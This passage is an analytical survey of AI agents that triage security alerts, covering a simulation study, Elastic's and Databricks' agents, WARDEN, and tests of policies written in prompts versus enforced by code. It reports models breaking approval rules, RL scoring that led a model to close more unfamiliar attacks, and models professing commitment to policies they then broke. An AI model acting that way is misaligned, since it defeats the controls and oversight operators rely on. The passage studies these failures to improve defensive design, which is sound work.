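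For closing alerts, the opposite problem is more dangerous. If 2% of alerts come from attacks, a system that closes every alert is wrong 2% of the time and so also meets a 5% limit. The limit therefore has to apply to attack alerts alone, and the team needs enough attack alerts with known outcomes to set the cut-off. Under Li's formula, a 1% limit requires at least 99. With fewer, the method finds no usable cut-off and sends every alert to analysts. Many companies have never recorded that many real attack alerts, and the guarantee holds only if future attacks resemble the recorded ones.

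### Training can change the policy

With the local models, a team can also change its escalation policy without editing a rule. Canale trained some of them further with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer. A model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and half a point for sending an attack for review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned nothing for sending a harmless alert for review.

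Under this scoring, a wasted review earns 1 point less than the correct decision, and a missed attack earns 1.5 points less. Closing an alert therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, which is a higher threshold than any security team would write into a policy.

Canale kept ten attack types out of the training examples and then tested the models on 83 alerts from attacks of those types. The model trained with a single pass over the examples closed 36% of these alerts. Reinforcement learning raised that share to between 43% and 86% in six attempts. A second ordinary pass over the examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%.

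Canale offers the point scheme as a possible explanation but could not confirm it, partly because the models' confidence was constant and so did not show the probability they assigned to an attack. When Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, wrong closures fell in one attempt and rose slightly in the other. Reinforcement learning also improved the local model in the complete pipeline, where it lost 4 attacks instead of 15, but that version was trained on every attack type. A team that tested only on familiar attacks would have concluded that the extra training made the model safer.

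### Attacks that the rules were not tuned for

The pipeline missed 82 of the 209 attacks because they raised no alert and so never received a verdict. Most were of unfamiliar types. Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the rules and 10 afterwards.

| Attack types | Attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the rules were tuned | 128 | 113 (88%) |
| Written afterwards | 81 | 14 (17%) |

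The three later simulations gave similar figures of 84% and 19%. Gemini 4 didn't change either number in the original runs, because neither a model at the end of a pipeline nor a risk threshold can recover an attack that never raised an alert. Among the new attack types, the detectors missed 67 attacks and the model lost none, so a team that examined only its model's mistakes would have overlooked nearly the whole problem.

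Canale attributes the fall to tuning, but the later types may simply be harder to detect, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tuning. Three of the ten involve copying unusually large amounts of data, which shows up only as a volume in a single log, and the pipeline had no detector for that. Three others, including the account that appears in two distant cities, were detectable almost only with a detector that Canale had left out because it raised far too many alerts.

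Some of the gap is therefore easy to close once someone notices it. Canale added baselines for how much data each person or service normally reads at a given hour, and these baselines flagged 17 of the 27 attacks that copied data in bulk. That would raise detection of the later types from 17% to about 38%, with no increase in false escalations. But Canale wrote the baselines after seeing which attacks the pipeline had missed, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the pipeline would detect the next unfamiliar type.

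### How far the numbers carry over

The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 employees. This rate gives Canale enough attacks to count, but it distorts any comparison between attacks and false escalations. The next table shows three results recalculated for a company that suffers one attack a month, assuming the number of harmless alerts and the share of attacks lost stay the same.

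| Comparison | In the simulation | One attack a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite as the only filter: reviews saved per attack lost | 2.6 | 3,900 |
| Closing condition for Flash-Lite: extra reviews per attack rescued | 1.2 | 1,700 |
| Complete pipeline with Gemini 4, later runs: reviews saved per attack lost | 16 | 23,000 |

At 15 minutes a review, Flash-Lite alone would save about 970 hours for each attack it missed. That is still a poor trade-off if an attack can shut the company down, but no longer an obviously absurd one. The complete pipeline would save about 5,750 hours, or roughly three years of one analyst's time. The change in density doesn't alter the ranking of the designs, but it makes the case for using a model at all much stronger.

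In the simulation, most of the alerts that analysts open concern real attacks. But with one attack a month, the complete pipeline would send them about 300 harmless alerts for every attack it detected, and they might start to skim.

The risk threshold may not transfer to a company of another size. The formula discounts a rule by the number of times it fires in the whole company, and most rules will fire about ten times as often in a company with ten times as many people. In the invented example, the two signals that produced a risk of 0.91 would then have weights of 0.27 and 0.40. Their combined risk would be 0.56, too low to raise any alert. Canale saw this kind of effect when enlarging the simulation. At ten times the size, false escalations from the simpler score rose only from 31 to 34 a day, but a related pipeline found only 32% of attacks when limited to ten false escalations a day,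 down from 62%.

Ordinary changes inside a company can have the same effect. One rule flags programs that no device has run before. In simulations with many attacks of this kind, the risk score detected 70% of them when employees installed no other new software. When they installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule fired so often that detection fell to 5%. A fixed threshold of 0.9 can therefore become stricter without anyone editing it, so a team that relies on one has to monitor how many alerts pass it.

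Canale also tried the detectors, without a language model, on the login records from Los Alamos that SENTINEL-RL used. Even when allowed 100 false escalations a day, the detectors raised only one alert that found the red team. Those records come from one source and lack the tables that link devices to people, so the risk score had almost nothing to combine.

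## Elastic and Databricks: how two companies' own security teams divide the work

Real security teams don't have the complete record of attacks that Canale's simulator provides, but their agents handle real alerts. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, and Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, have described the triage agents that their own security teams use. The companies reported all the figures themselves, and both sell the software their agents run on.

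### Closing an alert with a query

Elastic's security team receives tens of thousands of alerts a month. Its principle is to use a database query instead of a model for any check that a query can settle, because a query gives the same answer every time and uses no tokens. Every alert first goes through a workflow of ordinary code. If the alert contains an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 queries to find out whether the address belongs to the company or its staff, and closes the alert if any query finds a match.

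One query searches the logs of Okta, the service through which employees log in to the company's systems. In simplified form:

```
logins = okta_log.search(
    source_ip = alert.source_ip,
    event     = "sign-on policy evaluated",
    risk      = "LOW",
    since     = now - 24 hours)

if logins:
    close(alert, tag = "Closed: Okta PMFA IP")
```

"PMFA" refers to login methods that a fake website can't capture, such as a hardware key. If an employee has just logged in that way, other activity from the same address is probably theirs too.

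If the developer in the Lisbon alert is at the conference and has logged in to Okta from the hotel, the query finds the login and closes the alert. If a thief in Canada is using the key, the query finds no employee login from that address and the alert goes to a model. But if malware on the developer's own laptop were using the key, the request would come from the same address as the developer's login that morning, and the query would wrongly close the alert.

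The published query doesn't check whose login it found, whether the login succeeded or which method the person used, although Elastic's Okta settings may guarantee some of this. Elastic's earlier checks on alerts about AWS keys required a successful login within the past two hours using FIDO2, the standard behind hardware keys. The query's 24-hour window closes more harmless alerts but also gives an intruder who shares an employee's address far more time.

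Letting one matching query close an alert is the opposite of CORTEX's rule that one workflow can escalate it. If 16 queries each wrongly matched 1% of attack alerts, independently of one another, together they would close about 15% of those alerts (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Elastic limits this by having detection engineers tag each detection rule with the checks that apply to it. The workstation tag, for example, lets the workflow close an alert if the company's records list the machine as a managed device. That makes sense for an alert about a login from an unknown computer, but it would be a mistake for the encoded PowerShell command, because intruders run commands on managed laptops too. A missing tag does less harm than a wrong one, since an alert without the tag skips the check and goes to a model.

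### What passes to the agents

When no query closes an alert, code collects information from more than 20 sources, including the user's job and recent logins, other alerts from the past 72 hours, and earlier cases with the same addresses or files. An Initial Triage agent uses this information to classify the alert as "true positive" or "false positive", with high or low confidence. The workflow closes the alert if the result is a high-confidence "false positive" and opens a case otherwise.

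The workflow finds the verdict by searching the agent's answer for a piece of text. This is safe only if it searches just the first line, because the summary below may quote something an attacker wrote.

Once a case is open, code chooses specialised agents according to the type of alert. An alert from a Mac goes to a macOS agent, which has two minutes to trace the programs that led to the suspicious one and any files or connections that followed. An AWS alert goes to an AWS agent and to another that follows the same account across several clouds. Elastic forbids these agents from judging whether the activity is malicious. A Final Review agent decides that after reading the case. It can search Elastic's published threat research but can't query the logs.

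The separation is incomplete, because the case also contains the Initial Triage agent's assessment, so the final reviewer still sees an earlier opinion.

A high-confidence "false positive" from the Final Review agent also closes the alert. The queries, the first agent and the last agent can therefore each close an alert without an analyst seeing it. Elastic describes no condition that always escalates an alert regardless of what the agents decide, and it doesn't publish how many alerts are closed at each point or how many of those closures were wrong.

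The agents' cost gives the team a reason to keep adding queries. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compared two designs over 36,822 agent conversations. The specialised workflow cost $0.69 per alert, and a single agent with 14 sets of instructions to choose from cost $3.42. Even at the lower price, 10,000 alerts would cost $6,900, whereas an alert that a query closes uses no tokens.

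### From 60% to 92% agreement with analysts

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes another workflow at Elastic, in which agents comment on a case and an analyst closes it. At first, the agents had only the current alert and the logs they could search. They had no information on how analysts had handled earlier alerts from the same rule, or whether a user was new or about to leave. Their verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand.

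The team kept the same model and gave it more context. Code now fetches the investigation guide that detection engineers write for each rule, personnel data on people who have recently joined or will soon leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases from that rule over the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in the past cases, including verdicts that analysts rejected. Another follows the guide, queries the logs and gives a verdict, and a third writes the summary. Accuracy rose to 92%. The team made the changes at the same time, so the result doesn't show which kind of context helped most.

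Accuracy here means that the agent's verdict matched the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. This comparison can reveal both harmless activity judged to be an attack and attacks judged to be harmless, but only for alerts that became cases. Musquez doesn't report the number of cases or the share of real attacks that the agents recognised.

That share matters because knowing a rule's history can raise agreement without improving detection. Musquez gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts on 96% of those alerts but get the other two wrong.

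The analysts' labels also aren't independent of the agents, because analysts can read the summary before they decide. After the improvement, the team added a button in its chat tool that accepts the verdict, fills in the closing notes and closes the case, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The pattern-finding agent has instructions to treat the analyst's choice as the truth, so one hasty click can support the same wrong verdict for the next 30 days. The team could get a less biased measurement by asking analysts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the agents' answers.

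### When a closing rule goes stale

A bad closing rule fails more consistently than a model does. Suppose an intrusion raises five alerts and a model has a 30% chance of wrongly closing each one. If its mistakes were independent, it would close all five only about 0.2% of the time. Real mistakes are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but the model may still escalate at least one alert. A closing rule that matches the intrusion closes all five every time, so an intruder who discovers the rule can rely on it.

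Such a rule is often correct when written but can become wrong later. One of Elastic's earlier checks closes an alert about an AWS key if the request comes from a cloud address that the company controls. Cloud providers reassign addresses that customers give up. If Elastic's inventory still listed an old address, requests from its next holder would look like the company's own. Another check accepts the addresses of authorised suppliers such as Okta and Qualys, so a break-in at one of them could suddenly make that rule dangerous.

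A team is unlikely to notice when a closing rule goes out of date, because the figures it usually watches improve. The queue gets shorter, false escalations fall and the agents cost less. An outdated always-escalate condition is easier to notice because analysts see the extra alerts and complain.

Some rules for closing alerts go out of date more easily than others. A fixed list of approved addresses stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas the Okta query looks for a recent login each time, so its evidence expires after 24 hours without anyone editing the rule. But even the query always assumes that activity from an employee's address is harmless.

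Elastic tags each automated closure with its reason, so a reviewer can find every alert a particular check closed. With these tags, a team could watch for rules that suddenly start closing many more alerts. It could also replay alerts from past attacks and exercises to see whether any closing rule matches them. The replay needs no model calls, so the team could run it after every change.

The exception can also be advisory. According to Wazuh's *Alert triage*, customers of the Mobius triage service can write "hard" and "soft" rules for known behaviour. A hard rule closes a matching alert before the model runs, while a soft rule adds the customer's reason to the prompt and leaves the decision to the model. The soft rule requires a model call, but the model might detect that the familiar scanner has started to copy files.

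### A model for borderline matches

In *WARDEN*, Zane (2026) tested a design in which a model checks some exceptions. WARDEN triaged Wazuh alerts at Zane's employer, which monitors other organisations' networks. When an analyst finds an alert harmless, they can save a pattern from it, such as a file path or script name, with a note explaining why. Code compares new alerts with the saved patterns and closes those that match strongly.

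If an alert only partly matches a pattern, a model compares it with the pattern and the analyst's note and judges whether the same explanation applies. Alerts that remain open go to an investigating agent, which can search logs, device inventories and threat intelligence.

The note helps the model detect when an exception is too broad. But the model never checks a strong match, so a stale exception that still fits exactly closes the alert. Zane also points out that the patterns don't account for circumstances. For example, a system process that is harmless on a workday might be part of an attack at the weekend.

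The investigating agent returns a number from 0 to 100. Zane calls it confidence, but it describes how malicious the alert looks. It starts at about 50 and moves up or down with the evidence. A score below 30 means "false positive", a score above 70 means "true positive", and anything between goes to an analyst. Over six weeks in May and June 2026, analysts submitted 60 alerts:

| Result | Alerts |
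|---|---|
| Closed by the filter of known false positives | 9 |
| Investigated and judged harmless | 11 |
| Investigated and judged malicious | 8 |
| Investigated and left to an analyst | 32 |

The filter took about 0.1 seconds per alert. Investigations took about three minutes on average, or five when the challenger reviewed the verdict. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 results as good, including all nine closures by the filter.

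The ratings are encouraging but don't measure accuracy, since a result that left the decision to an analyst could also be rated good. All nine closures were correct, but with so few, the true error rate could still be as high as about 28%. The analysts also chose which alerts to submit, and Zane describes these as ambiguous in one place and simple in another, so the filter might close much more or much less than 15% of a full queue.

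The test provides no evidence on whether the model that handles borderline matches closes alerts correctly. All nine automatic closures took 0.2 seconds or less, which is too short for a model call, and every other alert went on to a full investigation.

Most of WARDEN's second opinions also go to alerts that an analyst will see anyway. The challenger reviews alerts that score between 30 and 70, come from the most severe rules, or may involve ransomware or web attacks. It reviewed 35 verdicts, changing the score in four cases and the verdict in none. If the agent followed those criteria, the 35 included the 32 cases left to an analyst and at least one "malicious" verdict. In that case, at most two of the 11 investigated alerts that WARDEN judged harmless got a second opinion, although an analyst is least likely to catch mistakes in that group.

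One of Zane's cases shows what a broad rule for closing alerts can hide. During working hours, an administrator removed 13 accounts from Enterprise Admins, the most powerful group in a Windows network. According to Zane, alerts about changes to such groups are nearly always harmless, so they are natural candidates for an exception.

WARDEN found that some of the accounts belonged to former employees and had kept these rights for three years after the company disabled the accounts. Another belonged to a vulnerability scanner. The agent couldn't determine which machine the administrator had used, so it left the case to an analyst. The removals were probably legitimate, but an exception for group changes would have hidden the gap in the evidence and the security weakness.

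### Databricks and its low-severity alerts

Databricks' analysts used to handle high- and medium-severity alerts first and look at low-severity ones when they had time. In *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino describe how the company gave the low-severity alerts to agents. In the first attempt, one model received all the data about an alert in a single prompt. It escalated half of the alerts because it had no information about what was normal for each source.

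The team replaced it with 17 agents, each handling one source of alerts. Any of them can call another agent that looks up addresses and domains in threat intelligence. Fixed filters run before the models and settle 30% to 95% of the alerts, depending on the source. A filter might close an alert about a trusted service account doing its usual work, so these rules need the same upkeep as Elastic's queries.

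For the remaining alerts, code picks instructions that match the alert's title and adds the user's alert history from the past six months. The model then returns "escalate", "monitor" or "close". The agents escalated several alerts because each was the third or fourth suspicious sign from one person, though no single sign was strong. Canale's risk score also combines weak signals, but with a formula.

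Some agents can call tools to search for more evidence, and a model might keep searching without reaching a decision. Code therefore limits how many calls of each kind an agent can make for one alert. To limit spending, code also stops a batch when the estimated cost reaches a cap, records the remaining alerts as skipped, and caps the number of alerts the agents handle in a day.

Databricks reports that agents review 100% of low-severity alerts, but this can be true only while the system stays below those caps. An intruder who set off thousands of trivial alerts might push a revealing one past the limit. Shapton and colleagues don't explain what happens to skipped alerts. Unless a later batch or an analyst picks them up, the spending cap effectively closes them regardless of risk.

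An escalation becomes a ticket in the incident response team's queue, where an analyst reads the original alert and the agent's analysis, and labels the ticket a false positive if they disagree. The system attaches the analyst's decision to its stored record of the agent's run, which includes the inputs and intermediate steps. The team uses these labelled records as a test set to evaluate prompt changes before releasing them.

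The labels cover only alerts that an agent escalated. The test set can therefore identify attacks that the old prompt caught and a new one would close, but not attacks that both would close. The corrections can teach an agent to escalate less, but they never include an attack that it should have escalated and didn't. The team plans to let analysts label alerts that the agents closed or chose to monitor, which would address both problems.

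The agents have so far triaged over 18,000 alerts, in a median of 10.5 seconds each, and escalated 3.2% of them, or about 580. Databricks estimates that the agents saved more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days. If the alert count covers the same period, that is about 22 minutes per alert. But analysts had left most of these alerts uninvestigated, so much of the estimated saving is for work that nobody was doing before.

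### Ten times likelier to be real

Shapton and colleagues also report that the low-severity alerts their agents escalated were roughly ten times as likely to be real as existing high- and medium-severity alerts. Even if every escalated alert was real, no more than about 10% of the high- and medium-severity alerts can have been. Analysts who worked in order of severity were therefore spending at least about nine in ten of those reviews on harmless alerts, while alerts more likely to be real waited in the low-severity queue.

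This doesn't prove that the severity labels were wrong, because the comparison sets a selected 3.2% of the low alerts against all the high and medium ones. Let b be the share of low alerts that are real, r the share of those that the agents escalate, and q the share of high and medium alerts that are real. Then

share of escalated low alerts that are real = r × b / 0.032.

If this equals 10q, then b = 0.32 × q / r. What the claim implies about the labels depends on r, the agents' recall:

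| Agents' recall on real low alerts | Chance that an average low alert is real, compared with a high or medium one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 times as high |
| 50% | 0.64 times as high |
| 32% | The same |
| 20% | 1.6 times as high |

If the agents catch every real alert, an average low alert is only a third as likely to be real as a high or medium one, and the labels are useful. If the agents catch fewer than about a third, the labels rank the alerts in the wrong order. Databricks hasn't published the agents' recall, so either could be true. (The calculation assumes that the 3.2% refers to all low alerts, including those the filters settle.)

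The result shows that a fixed severity label is a poor rule for closing alerts, because the same detection rule can fire on a routine event and on the fourth suspicious act by one user. A team that closed every low-severity alert would have missed everything the agents found. To compare the labels fairly, Databricks could run the same agents on its high- and medium-severity alerts.

A real alert isn't necessarily serious. Databricks' examples include a user who downloaded and ran cracked software. If a real high-severity alert involves ten times as much harm on average as a real low-severity one, closing an escalated low-severity alert carries the same expected harm as closing a typical high-severity one.

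The claim also leaves out the roughly 17,400 alerts that the agents didn't escalate. If 0.5% of those were real, the agents would have missed 87. If analysts reviewed a random 300 and found no real threats, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unescalated alerts were real, which would still allow for about 170. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 75 hours, or about 1% of the time that Databricks estimates it saved. The team should also sample alerts from each filter separately, because a random sample might include few or none from an outdated filter.

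### What customers can limit

Commercial triage agents differ in how much control buyers have over closing alerts automatically. CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, and customers use their own criteria and playbooks to decide whether to escalate, close or route an alert. CrowdStrike (2025) reports that the agent agreed with the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time, but doesn't report how many of the disagreements were missed attacks and how many were false escalations.

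Google Cloud lets customers restrict automatic investigations to particular detection rules, log sources or users, so a team can keep sensitive accounts away from the agent. The customer's playbooks determine which actions a verdict can trigger. TechInformed notes that Google has published the number of alerts its agent handled and the time it saved, but no false-positive rates.

Microsoft gives customers coarser controls. They can choose which types of alert the agent triages and can pause it, but the documentation describes no confidence cut-off for resolving an alert. Analysts can explain a correction in plain language, but the agent learns only from corrections to email alerts, and only when a user explicitly applies them. An administrator can later reject a correction that is no longer valid.

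Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* recommends that customers compare the agent's verdicts with analysts' decisions before switching on automatic closure. Once the results are reliable, it recommends allowing closure for one detection rule at a time and monitoring the closed alerts for real attacks more closely than the size of the queue.

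## SOCpilot: the same policy written in a prompt and enforced by code

Some rules in the designs above exist only in a prompt, such as CORTEX's escalation criteria and the standard for closing an alert that Tsegai and colleagues gave AIDA's judge. A May 2026 study of a system called SOCpilot tested how well models follow such rules. The researchers put a security policy in two models' prompts and checked the answers against the same policy written as code. One model broke the policy slightly less often with the text in its prompt than without it, and the other broke it more than twice as often.

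SOCpilot works after triage, when a model reads an incident and drafts a response plan for an analyst to review. Its error rates don't predict how often a triage model would ignore an escalation rule. But part of the lesson still applies to triage, because a team that writes "always escalate alerts about administrator accounts" in a prompt also relies on the model to follow the rule every time it applies.

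### Incidents, actions and rules

The researchers used 200 real incidents from one financial-sector security team. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, each wrote one plan per incident with the policy text and one without it, for 800 plans in all. A plan could contain five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, and restore a machine. The policy had four rules in three families:

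| Family | Rule | Times broken in 800 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory step | Contain the threat after a strong sign of a reverse shell, a connection through which an intruder sends commands | 0 |
| Order | Collect evidence before restoring a machine | 0 |
| Approval | Restore a machine only with approval | 431 |
| Approval | Isolate a machine only with approval | 35 |

The mandatory-step rule never fired because no incident contained the sign that triggers it, and no plan triggered the order rule. The results therefore only cover approval rules.

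Both versions of the prompt listed the five actions and marked the ones that need approval. The policy version added a line for each rule, with its severity, a short reason and the correction that the code would make. So the experiment compares brief approval labels alone with the same labels plus explicit rules.

### A plan with one step

Suppose a model proposes only to restore the machine. The verifier, which is ordinary code, finds that restoration needs approval and looks for one in the incident's data. There is none, so it deletes the step. In simplified form:

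```
plan before: [restore_host]
approvals:   []

violation:   rule = R3, family = approval, severity = hard
edit:        remove restore_host

plan after:  []
```

The empty plan complies with the policy but gives the analyst nothing to work with. SOCpilot has another mode that keeps the step and defers it to a person for approval, the equivalent of escalating an alert. That mode seems more sensible when an analyst will read the plan anyway, but the main results use deletion.

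### What the policy text changed

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule | 95% interval | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 30–43% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 82–91% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 47–61% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 40–54% | 89 | 9 |

Nearly all of Claude's extra violations were proposals to restore a machine. GPT's improvement is statistically significant, but the researchers consider it too small to matter in practice.

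The study doesn't establish why Claude got worse. The policy text mentions restoration, which the model may have taken as a suggestion. Claude may also have thought the rule allowed it to propose a restoration as long as a person approved it. That reading is reasonable because an analyst would review every plan. But the verifier counted each such proposal as a violation, so the 87% may partly reflect a disagreement about what the policy allows. Either way, a team would have the same problem, because the text it added to discourage unapproved restorations produced more of them.

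The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, with the models set to make their output as repeatable as possible. The number of restorations removed stayed between 422 and 435, and the number of isolations was always 35. These are totals, so individual plans may have changed from run to run.

### Why the verifier lost nothing useful

The verifier changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 actions. It never removed an action that the analysts had taken in the same incident. The researchers offer this as evidence that enforcement did not make the plans less useful, but their published counts show that the result follows from the set-up.

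To find out what the analysts had done, the researchers used keyword rules to translate the team's recorded tasks into the five actions. No task translated into a restoration, so every restoration a model proposed counted as something the analysts hadn't done. The data also contained no approval for any restoration, so the verifier deleted all 431 proposed restorations.

Isolation worked in a similar way. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the same translated tasks. The analysts had isolated a machine in 191 of the 200 incidents, which left nine without an approved isolation, and each row of the table above shows eight or nine isolations removed. The 466 deleted actions match, in kind and number, the restorations and isolations that only the models had proposed. The verifier could hardly have deleted an action that the analysts had taken, because the researchers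 counted any such action as approved.

The analysts' record of no violations in 200 incidents has the same explanation. An analyst who isolated a machine without asking for approval would still have counted as compliant. To measure compliance properly, a team would need a record that links each approval to the action it covers.

We therefore don't know how many of the deleted restorations were good ideas. Somebody presumably put most of the isolated machines back into service, but the translated records don't include this step.

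The action the models most often omitted was resetting administrator credentials. Analysts had done this in 191 incidents, which gave the models 764 chances to propose it, and they missed 515 (67%). No rule required a reset, so the verifier never added one.

A script that proposed collecting evidence, isolating the machine and resetting credentials in every incident would have included every action in the analysts' translated records. Of its 600 proposals, 582 (97%) would have matched those records, and the script would have broken the policy in only nine incidents (4.5%). These figures are calculated from the published counts, and the script was chosen after seeing what the analysts did. Even so, the translation evidently left too little variety in the records to test whether a model adapts its plan to the incident.

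### Policies in prompts and in code elsewhere

In a different test, policy text greatly reduced violations by a newer Claude model. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy, for example by transferring more than a set limit. The model made a forbidden call in 98.5% of these cases without the policy and in 14.8% with it. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. The improvement is so large partly because the model couldn't know the limits without the policy, whereas SOCpilot's models had the approval labels from the start.

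*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured what enforcing a policy in code adds when the policy is already in the prompt. The agents ran on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and handled customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Before any call could change a record, a gate written in code checked the call against the policy and either allowed it or returned an error that named the rule.

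| Calls that changed a record | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with gate | Shop, prompt only | Shop, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Followed the policy | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Share that broke it | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The gate removed most of the violations with little or no loss of legitimate calls, which increased in the shop. The airline's 66.3% depends on reading one rule strictly, so that the customer must confirm each change separately. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%.

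The customer-service agent could read the gate's error and try something else. A triage agent doesn't need to try again when its "benign" verdict conflicts with an always-escalate rule, because the code can send the alert to an analyst. An escalation rule is therefore easier to enforce than most policies, provided that code can check the rule's condition.

### What happens when the model changes

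If a team had written its policy prompt for GPT-5.2 and then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing the text, the share of plans that violated the policy would have risen from 47% to 87%. The verifier would have stopped both models' unapproved actions from reaching the analyst.

Other differences between models are much smaller. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in 96 workplace scenarios in which somebody pressed them to break a rule stated in the prompt. The models complied in 94% to 97% of runs. Compliance differed by about three percentage points in two of the three pairs of models, and did not differ measurably in the third.

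Adding a description of a rule-abiding assistant and invented memories of resisting pressure raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2%, the lowest of the three models, to 97.1%, the highest. The same text had no measurable effect on GLM or DeepSeek.

Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every answer expressed a strong commitment to the policy, even in the runs where the model later broke it. Asking a new model whether it will follow the escalation policy is therefore not a useful test.

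Many software teams don't seem to run a better test. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 cases in which open-source applications moved off a model that its provider had retired. Only 4.5% of the notes describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although 11% of the changes added at least one line of testing code. Of the applications that named their new model, only 8% had switched providers. A security team should therefore retest after an ordinary version upgrade as well as after a change of provider.

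A team with its policy in code can easily retest when it changes models, even if it doesn't let the code overrule the model. It can run the old and new models on last month's alerts and count how often each breaks a rule.

### A rule engine or a second model as judge

SOCpilot uses code, rather than a second model, to check the first model's plan against the policy, so the same plan and rules always produce the same edits. The rules are in a file with a fixed version, so an auditor can repeat an old check and tell whether a different result comes from a different plan or a different policy. Each violation has a type, a severity and a recorded edit, which a team can count without interpreting a model's explanation.

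Model judges are less repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older GPT models changed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts on identical inputs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The wording of the policy can matter too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested four small models that judged whether agents had behaved safely under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the share that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into a section at the start. A security team might well make that edit to help its analysts read the policy.

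Changing the rules from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the policy did affect their decisions. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra changes from rewording, so stronger models may be less sensitive to it. Some of its verdicts on clear cases still changed.

Model judges can detect errors that no rule covers. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted 416 errors into records of medical agents at work and compared how well a rule checker and six model judges detected them. The table shows each method's detection rate for some of these errors.

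| Inserted error | Rule checker | Majority of six model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required lab test | 100% | 95% |
| Used the wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Ordered the wrong drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported a value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types of error | 71% | 87% |

The checker and the majority together caught 97% of the errors, counting an error as caught if either flagged it. The study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because every correct record Ghafouri used had already passed the checker. The individual judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of these correct records. If one record in a hundred contained an error, about three in four warnings from the strongest judge would be false.

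The judges sometimes identified an error and still gave a "safe" verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine noted that the agent had reported a value contradicting the patient's record. A rule that compared the two values would have flagged the record every time.

For triage, these results support the division Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommended, in which code checks the exact conditions and a model judges the rest. If the model can add escalations but can't cancel the ones that code requires, its inconsistency can't weaken the fixed rules.

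### Code also enforces bad rules

The main objection to enforcement in code is that a wrong or incomplete policy gets enforced just as reliably as a good one. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an incomplete set of eight rules against six types of error on a simulated support desk. The rules caught every error of four types and none of the other two, which no rule covered.

Adding a rule is not always a good fix. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the agent to take its steps in a set order. It caught all 50 errors of a type the first eight rules had missed, and it raised no false alarms on the correct runs, which all came from the same script. But of the 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the first eight rules, it flagged 27. If a team tests an escalation rule only on tidy examples, the rule could likewise escalate too many alerts.

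Rules that a model drafts from a written policy need particular care. Yu and colleagues used a model to turn the two customer-service policies into rules for their gate. Of the 79 draft rules for the airline, 29 (37%) had a defect that would have kept them from working properly, as did 7 of the 53 (13%) for the shop. One draft would have stopped every conversation, because it blocked all actions until the customer had logged in, including the two lookups that perform the login.

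Ordinary code caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of available actions and the information each action takes. But it checks one rule at a time, so two rules that both pass can still conflict. In triage, one rule might allow an alert to close only after the account's owner has confirmed the activity, while another forbids the agent to contact employees. With both rules in place, every such alert goes to an analyst.

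The check also can't detect a working rule that does something other than what its author intended. In a third domain, a phone company, the policy required staff to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over earlier conversations that had ended well, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition worked for another action, restoring a customer's phone line, so deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction.

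A security team can replay a draft escalation rule over old alerts the same way. If the rule would have escalated nearly every alert that analysts had found harmless, its condition may be backwards. For a rule that closes alerts, the replay has to include past attacks, as with Elastic's queries.

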